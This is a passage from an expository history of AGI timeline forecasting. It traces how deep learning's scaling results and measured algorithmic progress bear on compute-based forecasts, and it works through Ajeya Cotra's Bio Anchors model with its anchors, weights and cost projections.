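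McCluskey expected AGI 10 to 30 years after the first use of brain-equivalent compute, with the probability highest in the mid to late 2030s. He expected a delay because a learning system needs far more computation to train than to run. He guessed that producing the abilities of a five-year-old child would take one to three years of brain-equivalent compute, and that developers would need between tens and thousands of such attempts to get a system that could develop to an adult level. At $500,000 an hour, a single year costs over $4 billion, so developers could afford few attempts until prices fell. He wrote that if AGI had not arrived by 2100, his approach would have been mistaken.

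This was a clear improvement on Moravec's method, because it estimated what it would take to find a working mind as well as to run one. It still relied on the number Hanson had asked Moravec for in 1998, which was how many attempts researchers would need. Nobody knew that number, and McCluskey's own range for it covered a factor of about a hundred.

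## 2012–2020: what deep learning showed about compute and ideas

Between 2012 and 2020, deep learning, the training of artificial neural networks with many layers, took over most of AI research. It provided the first large body of evidence on the question that had divided Moravec from his critics. Deep learning methods kept improving with more computation, so researchers could try to measure how much progress came from bigger computers and how much from better ideas.

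### Why more computing power used to buy little

In October 2006, programmers around the world were competing for a million-dollar prize from Netflix for better predictions of how its customers would rate films. The leading entry of 2007 combined 107 models from about half a dozen families. Averaging the models cancelled some of the random error in each.

According to Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, the team did not train one larger model, as a modern team might, because there "just wasn't a standard way" to get better results from far more computing power. Averaging 100 models that make independent errors reduces the noise about tenfold, but it does not remove errors that all the models share. Other popular methods also stopped improving. Making neural networks wider helped little, and deeper ones did not work.

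Deep networks failed because of how backpropagation trains them. It passes an error signal back from the output, layer by layer, to work out how each connection should change, and each layer multiplies the signal by some factor. If the factor is one half, the signal keeps an eighth of its strength after three layers but only about a millionth after twenty, so the layers nearest the input learn almost nothing. If the factor is two, the signal grows about a millionfold over twenty layers and training becomes unstable. In 2006, Geoffrey Hinton and Ruslan Salakhutdinov published a partial solution. They trained the layers one at a time, which gave a moderately deep network a good starting point.

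The knowledge objection fits this period well. With computers a thousand times faster, the Netflix teams could have averaged more models, but they would have gained little. Moravec's claim that computing power determines the pace of progress can be true only where researchers already have a method that can use that power.

### AlexNet and the growth of training runs

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, at the University of Toronto, entered a neural network called AlexNet in the ImageNet competition, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. AlexNet's five best guesses omitted the correct category for 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. The team had trained the network on 1.2 million labelled photographs for five to six days, using two graphics processors (GPUs), which were designed for video games and do many multiplications at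 once.

Both sides of the old dispute could cite this result as support. The type of network and the training method dated from the 1980s, and the biggest changes since then were in the number of photographs and the speed of the chips. But the team also used newer techniques, including a simpler response function for the artificial neurons that kept the error signal from fading.

In *AI and compute* (2018), Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of the AI company OpenAI estimated the training compute of well-known systems from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that taught itself the board game Go. The compute used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold, or about eighteen doublings, whereas at the pace of Moore's law it would have grown sevenfold.

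OpenAI later corrected some of the numbers. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* preserves the original wording, which gave a doubling time of 3.5 months and compared it with a Moore's law doubling time of 18 months, which would have yielded a 12-fold gain. The current version gives 3.4 months and two years. These corrections barely affect the argument, but the trend did not last. Compute that doubles every 3.4 months grows more than elevenfold a year, far faster than chips get cheaper, so most of the growth had to come from spending. Even if chip prices halved every two years, the cost of a training run would rise from $10 million to more than $40 billion within four years. Within two months of OpenAI's analysis, Carey (2018) warned in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that such growth would soon become unaffordable.

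Growth in training compute slowed almost at once. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI announced in May 2020, took about twice the training compute of AlphaGo Zero. Had the 2018 trend continued, the increase would have been more than 500-fold. Across 93 systems released between September 2012 and February 2022, training compute doubled about every six months, which is still about four times as fast as Moore's law.

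OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, the overview that accompanies the chart, names algorithms, data and compute as the three drivers of progress. It describes the first two as difficult to track and compute as "unusually quantifiable". Yudkowsky had complained in 2006 that futurists talked about hardware because it was easy to measure. The chart tracks only compute, so it cannot show how much compute contributed to progress, and the overview concedes that massive computation sometimes only exposes the weaknesses of current algorithms.

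### The Bitter Lesson and the scaling laws

In his March 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), drew a general conclusion from seventy years of AI. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, he wrote, researchers built their own understanding of the problem into their programs. This helped for a while and was satisfying, but progress then stalled, and simpler methods that relied on search or learning overtook those programs once computers were fast enough. He called the lesson bitter because researchers would rather succeed through insight.

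Sutton's essay contradicts much of what Yudkowsky wrote in 2002 about a mind made of many specially designed parts. It challenges the later knowledge objection less, because somebody still has to find general methods that keep improving with more computation. The Netflix contestants of 2007 had plenty of data and believed in learning from it, but they had no such method.

In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which put numbers on how one such method improves. A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a large body of text. Its "loss" measures how badly it predicts: the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The researchers trained many models of different sizes and found that the loss follows a power law. If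 the model's size and the amount of text suit the computing budget,

loss = (C₀ ÷ C)^0.05

where C is the training compute and C₀ is a constant fitted to the data. Because the exponent is so small, every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89. Suppose a model starts with a loss of 3.0.

| Training compute | Loss | Typical probability given to the correct token |
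|---|---|---|
| 1× | 3.00 | 5% |
| 10× | 2.67 | 7% |
| 1,000× | 2.12 | 12% |
| 1,000,000× | 1.50 | 22% |

These returns are slow but regular, and they held over many orders of magnitude. Yudkowsky thought Moravec's forecast had failed because nobody knew what result a given amount of computing power would produce. Researchers now knew the answer for this one kind of result.

Muehlhauser had asked in 2013 for a measure that improves predictably and that, at some level, reliably implies AGI. Loss meets only the first condition, because nobody knows what loss a model with human-level abilities would have. GPT-3, for example, had 117 times as many parameters (adjustable connections) as its predecessor GPT-2, and its loss fell roughly as the curve predicted. But it could pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions, which GPT-2 could barely do, and no one had predicted this from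 the curve.

### Gwern Branwen changes his mind

GPT-3 converted at least one well-known sceptic of hardware extrapolation, Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous American writer whose essays on AI have had many readers among the people building it. In *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*, a conversation from August 2024, Branwen recalled reading Moravec and Kurzweil in the mid-2000s. He took them to be arguing that once a supercomputer matched the brain, the right algorithm would appear. He found this "ludicrous" because he thought algorithms needed deep insight and difficult mathematics. Until about 2010, he expected AGI well after 2050.

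AlexNet made him wonder whether this was an isolated success or what Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg had been predicting. Over the following years he watched datasets and models grow and the models handle a wider range of tasks. He regarded GPT-3 as the crucial test, because it was one of the largest increases in scale in the history of neural networks and was not confined to a narrow task such as Go. If scale mattered little, its results should have been dull. When he saw the chart of how GPT-3 learned from examples, he concluded that "Legg and Moravec and Kurzweil were right!"

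He was recalling this four years later, but what he wrote at the time agrees with it. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, his 2020 essay on GPT-3, Branwen wrote that Moravec's forecasts of insect-level prototypes in the 2010s and the first "sub-human systems" in the 2020s "are holding up". In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, from May 2022, he attributed deep learning's improvement "almost entirely" to "hardware and making better use of hardware". Making better use of hardware is what programmers do, so this explanation still gives them a good deal of the credit. *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* (2026) goes further, crediting Moravec with "vindication" and asking "why were we all wrong?" But Branwen generated those questions with the help of two language models, so the 2020 essay is better evidence of his own view.

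Branwen argues that compute comes first because small choices, such as how fast a network adjusts its connections, can decide whether it works at all. A researcher who can do only a few runs will usually see them fail and give up on a sound idea. Suppose that one combination of settings in fifty works. Five attempts then have about a 10% chance of finding one, and two hundred attempts have a 98% chance. Once something works, the researcher can simplify it and find out why. Published papers leave out most of this trial and error and present the result as the product of insight. Branwen thinks this is why outsiders, and even researchers in other labs, overrate insight.

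Branwen's best example is the residual network, a design that lets signals skip layers so that they do not fade. It transformed deep learning in 2015. He says researchers had published the idea in 1988 and that it worked, but only on networks too small to be useful, so the field forgot it.

This adds a link between faster computers and discovery that Moravec's argument lacked. Moravec had told Hanson that discovery took luck and that luck took enough lottery tickets, but he counted researchers as the tickets. Branwen counts experiments instead, and faster computers let researchers run more of them. The history of the residual network also raises a problem for Branwen's argument, however. The forgotten ideas that were correct are easy to pick out in hindsight, but in 1988 they sat among many wrong ones, and a forecaster could not have used the price of computing to predict when somebody would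 sort them out.

### Measuring hardware against software

In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), Katja Grace, then working with Yudkowsky's institute, compared how much algorithms and hardware had contributed to progress. She collected performance records in logic problems, board games, the factoring of large numbers, physics simulation, industrial optimisation and machine learning. Algorithms had contributed roughly 50% to 100% as much as hardware. The comparison counts doublings, so where hardware improved a millionfold, better algorithms brought a further gain of between a thousandfold and a millionfold.

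Most of the improvements came in small steps that formed fairly smooth curves over several years. That is some evidence for Hanson's picture of thousands of small insights, and against the idea that knowledge advances mainly in unpredictable leaps. But people keep long records only for problems they already know how to state and score, and McCluskey's warning that fields where progress has stopped attract few studies also applies here.

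Hernandez and Tom Brown measured the yearly decline in the compute needed to train neural networks to a fixed level of performance. Matching AlexNet took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012, a halving every 16 months. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* (2020), which summarizes their work, reports a halving every 17 months for a later and better image classifier. Efficiency improved faster in other fields. The Transformer, the network design behind GPT-3, matched an earlier translation system with 61 times less compute three years later, and AlphaZero matched AlphaGo Zero with eight times less compute one year after its release.

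The faster figures deserve caution because they cover short periods that end with a famous success, and because they are sensitive to which results are compared. In the original Transformer paper, for example, the new design's speed-up ranges from none to more than 300-fold depending on the comparison, and every way of calculating it has obvious problems.

### What the chess experiments found

Chess allows a cleaner test, because old programs still run on new machines and can play the same opponents as new programs. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, commissioned such experiments from Michael Hippke and summarised them in a comment under *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He compared Fritz, which won the 1995 world computer chess championship, with the much later Stockfish 8. He avoided newer versions of Stockfish that contain a neural network because training them took a lot of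 computation, and he wanted to count only the computation used during play.

A contestant with modern software could have won in 1995 using about a fiftieth of the winner's computing power. Winning with the old software on modern hardware would have cost far less than a thousandth of what it did in 1995. By this measure, hardware had contributed several times as much as software, although investment in software had grown much faster.

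Christiano then asked how each kind of progress helps a contestant reach the 2015 standard. By this measure, software looked far more important, because the old program basically cannot reach that standard with any amount of computing power.

Both answers can be right, as an invented example shows. Suppose two programs reach the following ratings, with computing power measured in multiples of the 1995 champion's computer.

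| Computing power | Old program | New program |
|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 2,100 | 2,500 |
| 1 | 2,500 | 2,900 |
| 1,000 | 2,800 | 3,300 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,900 | 3,500 |

There is no fixed ratio for how much hardware better ideas can replace, because the ratio depends on the level of performance. To reach 2,500, the new program needs one fiftieth of the computing power that the old one needs. To reach 3,300, the new program needs a thousand units, while the old one would need far more than a million, which is over a thousand times as much. The old program's curve flattens sooner, so perhaps no amount of computing power would get it to 3,300.

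The same point resolves most of a puzzle that Yudkowsky raised in the dialogue. In her 2020 compute-based forecast, Ajeya Cotra assumed that the computing power needed for a fixed task halves every two to three years. Yudkowsky calculated that this rate implied a gain of about 50-fold since 2006. He argued that if ideas had contributed only this much, someone with the methods of 2006 and 50 times the computing power should be able to reproduce any result of 2021, including professional-level Go, and he thought this was plainly false.

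That claim is false, but the measured rates do not imply it. Hernandez and Brown measured the compute needed to match AlexNet, whose performance the field had already reached when their period began. The compute needed to reach the level of 2021 with the methods of 2006 is a different quantity, and it may be infinite. Yudkowsky's example shows that a rate measured at an older standard can badly understate how much ideas contribute at a newer one.

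Mark Xu, another commenter under the dialogue, suggested a way to combine the two. In his model, each algorithm has a range of computing power over which more helps, and returns diminish steeply beyond it. A new algorithm performs about as well as the older one within the older one's range, and its main advantage is that its own range is wider. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, asked why progress should stay smooth when researchers switch between very different algorithms. Xu's model assumes that it does but doesn't explain why.

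### Estimates for language models up to 2026

The figure most writers use for language models comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, who found that the training compute needed for a given performance fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) relies on this figure to argue that anyone monitoring large computers must keep lowering the threshold for monitoring, since each year a smaller machine can train the same system. Ho's team gave a wide range for the halving time, 5 to 14 months, which means the compute needed fell by a factor of between 1.8 and 5.3 a year.

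In December 2025 Ho and colleagues published *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which places models on a common scale of ability even when they were tested on different benchmarks. They found somewhat faster progress than before, though broadly consistent with earlier work. The same month Aaron Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's Technical Governance Team, compared models released between 2023 and 2025 and estimated the fall at roughly 16 to 60 times a year. He described this as a quick analysis that might contain major mistakes.

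| Measurement | Fall in compute per year |
|---|---|
| Matching AlexNet, 2012–2019 | 1.7 times |
| Matching an early translation system, over three years | about 4 times |
| Language models, 2012–2023 | about 3 times (1.8 to 5.3) |
| Catching up with recent models, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 times |

After two years, a threefold annual fall in the compute requirement leaves a ninth of the original, while a sixtyfold annual fall leaves less than a three-thousandth. An AGI forecast that relies on this rate will shift by years depending on the estimate used.

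The estimates differ partly because they cover different kinds of training. Ho's 2024 study covers the initial training on text, while Scher's figure includes the further training that turns a model into a useful assistant. Scher also measured how much compute developers need to match a level of capability that somebody has already reached. This should be less than the first developer needed, because latecomers can train on the output of the leading models and copy what worked. The compute needed to reach a level first matters more for the date of AGI.

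The way researchers calculate algorithmic progress adds to the uncertainty. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that they seldom observe it directly. Instead, they take the total gain in capability, subtract what extra compute should have produced, and attribute the rest to algorithms. That remainder also includes any other improvements, such as better training text.

### When better algorithms need bigger computers

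The usual estimates also assume that an improvement saves the same proportion of compute for everyone. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested this by removing well-known innovations from small language models one at a time. Ho's 2024 study implied a total efficiency gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. The innovations that Gundlach's team removed accounted for less than 10-fold, and the total was still under 100-fold after adding others from published work.

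Experiments with models of different sizes accounted for most of the missing gain. The Transformer is only slightly more efficient than the type of network it replaced when training uses little compute, but its advantage grows as compute increases. Extrapolating this trend to the largest training runs brought the total gain accounted for to nearly 7,000-fold. Better algorithms have therefore helped companies at the frontier far more than people who train small models, whose gains have come at a rate closer to that of ordinary hardware progress.

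Suppose that capability equals k × log(compute) + b. A new idea that raises b adds the same amount of capability at every level of compute, while one that raises k adds more as compute grows. Ho and colleagues assumed in their main estimate that all progress raises b, but acknowledged that some of it might raise k. They left the question for later work because measuring it would require models trained with similar methods at very different scales.

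*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an extreme version. Let T stand for training compute and A for the quality of algorithms. The conventional model is capability = A × T. In the alternative, this holds only until A reaches T, after which capability stays at T². With T at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 lifts capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A to 1,000 adds nothing until somebody builds a larger computer. Nobody claims that AI follows this formula exactly, but it shows how an idea can be worthless until there is enough compute to use it, and then become extremely valuable.

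### Did compute find the ideas?

Everyone in this dispute accepts that deep learning needed both hardware and ideas. They disagree about which one was scarce.

In another comment under the dialogue, Shulman argued that forecasters should give most of their attention to computing power because it has changed the most, growing by many orders of magnitude while the number of people working on AI and its software has grown by only a few. He pointed out that new algorithms often work badly on old hardware, which suggests that much software research adapts to each new generation of machines. If so, part of the measured progress in algorithms is due to hardware.

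Kosoy replied that Shulman was comparing the wrong quantities. The number of researchers determines how fast knowledge accumulates, so even a workforce that never grows will know far more after twenty years than it did at the start. Ideas can therefore contribute a great deal even when the workforce grows slowly. Her objection is correct, but it does not address the experiments with old and new software that Shulman had also cited, which do not depend on counting researchers. The chess results among those experiments, however, support opposite conclusions at different levels of play.

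Another exchange, *Implementing old methods more vigorously*, takes its title from the claim that this is more or less how deep learning began. The reply is that methods from ten or fifteen years earlier can't simply be run on GPUs and be expected to work, and that finding out how to scale a method is itself an innovation. The vanishing error signal supports the reply, because a researcher in 2005 with a modern data centre would still have seen a twenty-layer network fail to learn.

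But with thousands of experiments a day, that researcher or somebody else might have found the remedies within a few years. If laboratories had instead had the Transformer paper in 2008, without any new chips, they could have built small versions at once, but judging by Gundlach's results, those versions would have shown little advantage over what they replaced. The laboratories might well have put the paper aside, as the field did with the residual network. These thought experiments prove nothing, but they favour the view that compute led researchers to the ideas more than Yudkowsky's account of 2006 allowed.

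Yudkowsky has conceded part of this. He wrote in 2021 that, judging by his reaction to AlphaGo and GPT-3, he had underestimated how well AI designs would generalise without special adjustments for each field. He also granted that stacking more layers had taken "a pretty large bite" out of the knowledge that building AI requires. His 2006 framework had allowed computing power to substitute for understanding, but it replaced more understanding than he had expected.

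The framework should not treat the available computing power and the power that AGI requires as independent. If many ideas work well only on larger machines, and researchers need those machines to find them, the requirement falls partly because the available power rises. In the earlier example with the lower requirement, a halt in hardware growth lengthened the wait from 20 years to 60. If half of the progress in knowledge had also depended on hardware growth, the wait would have been 120 years.

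Gundlach and colleagues therefore expect that limits on chips or energy would slow algorithmic progress too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* offers another explanation for their finding. Researchers may have developed ideas suited to ever larger computers because they expected computers to keep growing. If that growth stopped, the same researchers might look for ideas that get more out of a computer of fixed size, as programmers did with old game consoles. The record since 2012 cannot show which explanation is right, because computers have kept growing throughout that period.

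## 2020: Ajeya Cotra's compute model of AI timelines

Ajeya Cotra wrote *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors*, which most readers call Bio Anchors, for Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving). She wrote most of it between May 2019 and July 2020, according to Cotra (2022), *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, and posted it that September. A biological anchor is a quantity from biology, such as the brain's computing speed, that a forecaster uses to estimate what AI will require. Bio Anchors also used two measurements from deep learning that Moravec had lacked: how much computation it takes to train a neural network of a given size, and how fast better algorithms reduce that amount.

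In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, had put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more. In an interview with Filan (2021), *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Cotra said that Open Philanthropy mainly needed to know whether there was a plausible story for transformative AI arriving in the next ten to twenty years. If so, it would spend more on AI risk and could make specific bets, because it would probably know which companies would build the system and perhaps even which designs they would use. If nothing was likely for thirty years or more, slower investments such as work with high-school students would look better.

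Transformative AI is AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra defined this more precisely as a tenfold increase in the rate of economic growth, so that the world economy would double in about two and a half years instead of 25. Such AI need not match people at everything. For her calculation, she assumed that developers would train one large model and run many copies of it, and she asked when someone could afford to train it.

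### From running a mind to finding one

Cotra thought that forecasts like Moravec's and Kurzweil's gave dates that were too early because they left out the computation needed to find the program to run on a brain-equivalent computer. McCluskey had made a rough allowance for this in 2017, but Cotra built her model around it. In one of her middle scenarios, training takes 3 × 10^34 operations, which would take a computer as fast as the brain about a trillion years.

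Cotra also gave a probability for each year instead of a single date. In her experience, people who discussed the subject either expected AGI any day because brain-equivalent hardware had become cheap, or thought deep learning could never produce AGI and guessed it was seventy years away. She thought both groups were too confident. A forecast that included the cost of training could fall between these views, since training might cost far more than running a brain-sized program and still become affordable within decades.

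### The brain's speed and the machine's

Her colleague Joseph Carlsmith estimated the brain's computing power in a separate study. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, used four methods:

1. The mechanistic method adds up what the brain's parts do.
2. The functional method takes a region whose work computers can already imitate and scales up from it, as Moravec did with the retina.
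3. The limit method uses physics. A brain that runs on about 20 watts at body temperature can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second, which sets a ceiling if every operation erases at least one bit.
4. The communication method takes the amount of information that brain cells pass to one another as a clue to how much they compute.

Cotra relied mainly on the first. The brain has up to 10^15 synapses, each of which passes on a signal about once a second, and imitating one signal takes perhaps one to ten operations. That gives roughly 10^15 FLOP/s. Sceptics suspect that much more computation happens inside each neuron. But synapses outnumber neurons about a thousand to one, so the processes inside a neuron would have to require more than a thousand times as much computation as a signal at a synapse to dominate the total.

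Carlsmith's range for matching the brain ran from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, and in Open Philanthropy's summary he said 10^15 was more likely than not enough. Moravec's 10^14 and Kurzweil's 10^16 both fall within that range. Two decades of neuroscience had not overturned the old estimates or narrowed them much.

Cotra then estimated how fast a machine designed with 2020 methods would have to run. She thought a transformative model could do without some of the brain's abilities, which might reduce the computation needed by a factor of ten. But engineers usually do worse than evolution. Eyes have better resolution than cameras and take far less energy to make. Solar panels capture more of the sun's energy than leaves do but are much more expensive to manufacture. Paul Christiano had compared a range of such pairs and found that human designs were typically 100 to 1,000 times less energy-efficient.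 Cotra also compared AI systems with animals. AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that played the video game StarCraft, used about as much computation as a honeybee's brain, and she found it reasonable to call it about as sophisticated as a bee. Weighing all this, she settled on ten times the brain's speed, or 10^16 FLOP/s, with a very wide margin of error.

This adjustment matters because the brain's computing power is the same in every year. A forecaster in 1960 could have started from the same 10^15 FLOP/s and subtracted sixty years of expected algorithmic progress, which would have given a much lower requirement for 2020 than Cotra's. She acknowledged this problem to Filan, but answered that human designs would have compared worse with nature in 1960, so the penalty would have been larger then. She also made the margin of error wide enough that ten years of algorithmic progress in either direction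 would barely change the result. The answer is reasonable, but it makes all of the model's assumptions about the quality of AI designs in 2020 depend on a comparison with cameras, leaves and bees.

### From the model's size to the cost of training it

Cotra assumed that a transformative model would run its whole network between once every ten seconds and ten times a second, and that each parameter, or adjustable connection, would account for 1 to 100 operations per run. For a model running at 10^16 FLOP/s, these assumptions give a median of about 3 × 10^14 parameters, roughly 1,700 times as many as GPT-3.

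Larger networks need more training examples. Cotra used a power law:

number of examples = constant × (number of parameters)^0.8

Theoretical results suggested that the number of training examples a model needs grows as its size raised to an exponent of about 1. The scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues implied an exponent of 0.37 or 0.74, depending on the measure, and an older study of several kinds of learning implied 1.39. With an exponent of 0.8, a model ten times as large needs about six times as many examples. Cotra's median for the full-sized model was about 10^13 examples.

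What counts as one example depends on the task. A language model gets feedback immediately after predicting a word, while a program that plays StarCraft may play for ten minutes before the game is won or lost. A student may work on a mathematics problem for an hour before checking the answer. In natural selection, the feedback is whether an animal has reproduced, which takes most of a lifetime to determine. Cotra called this delay the effective horizon length and measured it in subjective seconds. One subjective second is the time in which the model processes as much as a person does in a second. For a model that reads, that is three or four words.

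The cost of training follows from these three quantities:

training compute = FLOP per subjective second × horizon in seconds × number of examples

With the medians above, the training compute comes to 10^16 × H × 10^13, or H × 10^29 FLOP, where H is the horizon. Cotra's published distributions centre on a figure ten times higher, H × 10^30, probably because she combined full ranges of values rather than just their midpoints.

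H could be anything from one second to 10^9 seconds (32 years), so Cotra divided this range into three anchors: short, medium and long. Their midpoints on a logarithmic scale are about 30 seconds, nine hours and one year. Multiplying each midpoint, in seconds, by 10^30 gives roughly 3 × 10^31, 3 × 10^34 and 3 × 10^37 FLOP, close to the medians in her report.

Karnofsky wrote in *Forecasting transformative AI* that the horizon was the most contentious part of the analysis among the technical reviewers. He gave the example of a model learning to write essays. If it must write a whole essay before it receives a mark, each training example is long and takes a lot of compute. But it might instead practise writing a good next sentence, and then produce an essay by doing this repeatedly. It was unknown whether scientific research could be broken up in the same way. Cotra saw some evidence for longer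 horizons in programs that played games. Those that played Atari games in 2015 looked only about seven seconds ahead, while those that played StarCraft and Dota around 2020 looked five to ten minutes ahead.

As a test, Cotra proposed training a model on many levels of a puzzle game that takes a good player an hour and gives no score until the puzzle is solved. If training took much less compute than an hour-long horizon implied, she would give more weight to the short-horizon anchor. Nobody had studied the question directly.

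### The six anchors

Three more anchors estimate the training compute in other ways. The table gives Cotra's median estimate for each of the six, how fast she expected better algorithms to reduce it, and the largest total reduction she allowed. Each weight is the probability that the anchor describes the workable route that needs the least compute.

| Anchor | What training must match | Median FLOP with 2020 methods | Weight | Requirement halves every | Largest reduction |
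|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | one person's learning from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% | 3.5 years | 100-fold |
| Short horizon | brain-sized network, feedback within 17 minutes | 10^31 | 20% | 3 years | 100-fold |
| Genome | brain-speed model with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% | 3 years | 1,000-fold |
| Medium horizon | brain-sized network, feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 2 years | 1,000-fold |
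| Long horizon | brain-sized network, feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10^38 | 15% | 2 years | 10,000-fold |
| Evolution | all animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% | 2 years | 100,000-fold |
| None of these | more than any anchor allows | – | 10% | – | – |

(The research institute Epoch AI, in its guide to the model, gives 15% for the short horizon and 20% for the long one. Other summaries have them as in the table.)

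The lifetime anchor multiplies the brain's 10^15 operations a second by 10^9 seconds to get 10^24 operations, only about ten times as many as DeepMind used to train AlphaStar. Cotra raised the median to 10^28, largely because human-made systems tend to be less efficient than natural ones. She still gave the anchor little weight, because every model trained so far had needed much more experience than a person to learn the same task. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10^17 operations, so 10^24 would have cost $10 million, and she doubted that transformative AI could be built for so little without somebody having already done it. She therefore reduced the probability of low-cost routes, steeply at $1 million and not at all at $30 billion.

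For the evolution anchor, Cotra multiplied the time since the first neurons (about 10^16 seconds) by the number of animals alive at any moment (about 10^20 to 10^21) and by the computation of a typical nervous system, which she assumed was similar to a tiny worm's. The result, 10^41, is towards the low end of Shulman and Bostrom's 2012 estimate when their rates are converted into totals. The anchor assumes that engineers would have to repeat the whole search that produced the human brain, with no better method than natural selection.

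The genome anchor is a compromise between these two. Evolution searched through genomes, which are far smaller than brains and contain instructions for growing them. The human genome holds about 7.5 × 10^8 bytes, so this anchor assumes a model with that many parameters that still uses as much compute per second as the full-sized one. The power law then requires only about 3 × 10^8 examples, but each would be very long, because it takes years of life to show how well a genome works. With a horizon of six years, training takes about 6 × 10^32 FLOP, and the same tenfold correction as before brings this near Cotra's median. She gave the anchor a weight of 10% because researchers did not build models like this, and the nearest attempts had not worked very well.

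Cotra called the weights on her six anchors the "most subjective and fraught part of the exercise". As a check, she weighted the anchors equally and found that the median date hardly moved. The probabilities for the next five and ten years changed considerably, though, and Open Philanthropy cared most about the near term.

### When somebody could pay

For each year, Cotra compared the compute that training would require with the compute that a developer could buy:

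compute required = requirement with 2020 methods ÷ improvement in algorithms since 2020

compute affordable = FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on one training run

Cotra expected the price of computing to halve every 2.5 years. It had recently been halving only every three or four years, but she thought new chips might restore the older trend. Hardware had improved by about twelve orders of magnitude over the previous 75 years, and she guessed that it would improve by about six more over the next eighty.

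The most expensive published training run, AlphaStar's, had cost about $1 million. Cotra expected spending to reach $1 billion by 2025 and then double every two years until it levelled off at 1% of the largest country's gross domestic product (GDP). She based this ceiling on the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, which suggest that a government can spend about 0.75% of GDP for four years. For AI, she allowed 1% for five years. She assumed the whole project would cost five times as much as its final training run, which leaves 1% of one year's GDP for that run. Some readers told her that a ceiling of up to a trillion dollars was absurdly high, while others thought it was far less than transformative AI would be worth.

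Cotra trusted the trend in algorithmic progress least. For most anchors, she assumed that the compute needed to train a transformative model would halve every two to three years. This was slower than the 16 months that Hernandez and Brown had measured in image recognition, because researchers there had worked directly on reducing training compute and could test their success, which nobody could do for a transformative model that did not exist. She told Filan that she had "basically nothing to go on" for the limits on total improvement. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports a later comparison with data from 2020 to 2025, which found that she had underestimated how fast spending, prices and algorithms together would increase the effective supply of compute.

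### One anchor from start to finish

The medium-horizon anchor, which has the largest weight, requires 3 × 10^34 FLOP with the methods of 2020. This requirement halves every two years until it has fallen a thousandfold in 2040. A dollar buys 10^17 FLOP in 2020, and that amount doubles every 2.5 years. Spending starts at $1 billion in 2025 and doubles every two years. It reaches the ceiling around 2043 if American GDP was $21 trillion in 2020 and grows by 3% a year.

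| Year | FLOP per dollar | Spending on one run | Compute affordable | Compute required | Chance that it is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4 × 10^17 | $1 billion | 4 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^33 | 1% |
| 2030 | 1.6 × 10^18 | $6 billion | 9 × 10^27 | 9 × 10^32 | 5% |
| 2035 | 6 × 10^18 | $32 billion | 2 × 10^29 | 2 × 10^32 | 17% |
| 2040 | 2.6 × 10^19 | $180 billion | 5 × 10^30 | 3 × 10^31 | 39% |
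| 2045 | 1 × 10^20 | $440 billion | 4.5 × 10^31 | 3 × 10^31 | 52% |

The affordable amount of compute passes the median requirement in about 2044. Cotra's dates are somewhat later because her curves flatten gradually before they reach their limits, while this simplified version grows at the full rate until it reaches them.

The last column converts the gap into a probability, assuming that the true requirement follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude (a round figure chosen for illustration). In 2035 the affordable compute is 2.9 orders of magnitude below the median requirement, so a developer could succeed only if the true requirement were about a thousand times lower than the median. That gap is almost one standard deviation, and about 17% of the curve lies below that point.

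Cotra calculated this chance for every anchor, multiplied each chance by the anchor's weight, and added the results to get an overall forecast for a given year. The same simplified assumptions give the following figures for 2050, when a developer could afford about 2 × 10^32 FLOP.

| Anchor | Median requirement in 2050 | Chance that 2 × 10^32 is enough | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
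| Lifetime | 10^26 | 98% | 5% | 5% |
| Short horizon | 10^29 | 87% | 20% | 17% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^30 | 73% | 10% | 7% |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^31 | 61% | 30% | 18% |
| Long horizon | 10^34 | 29% | 15% | 4% |
| Evolution | 3 × 10^36 | 8% | 10% | 1% |
| Total | | | | about 53% |

Cotra's full model gives a probability of about 47% for 2050. The short and medium horizons contribute two thirds of the total in the table, so rejecting the genome and evolution anchors as fanciful gives a reader little reason to reject the forecast.

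The published distribution gives a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting more precision than she had.

### How far the answer moves

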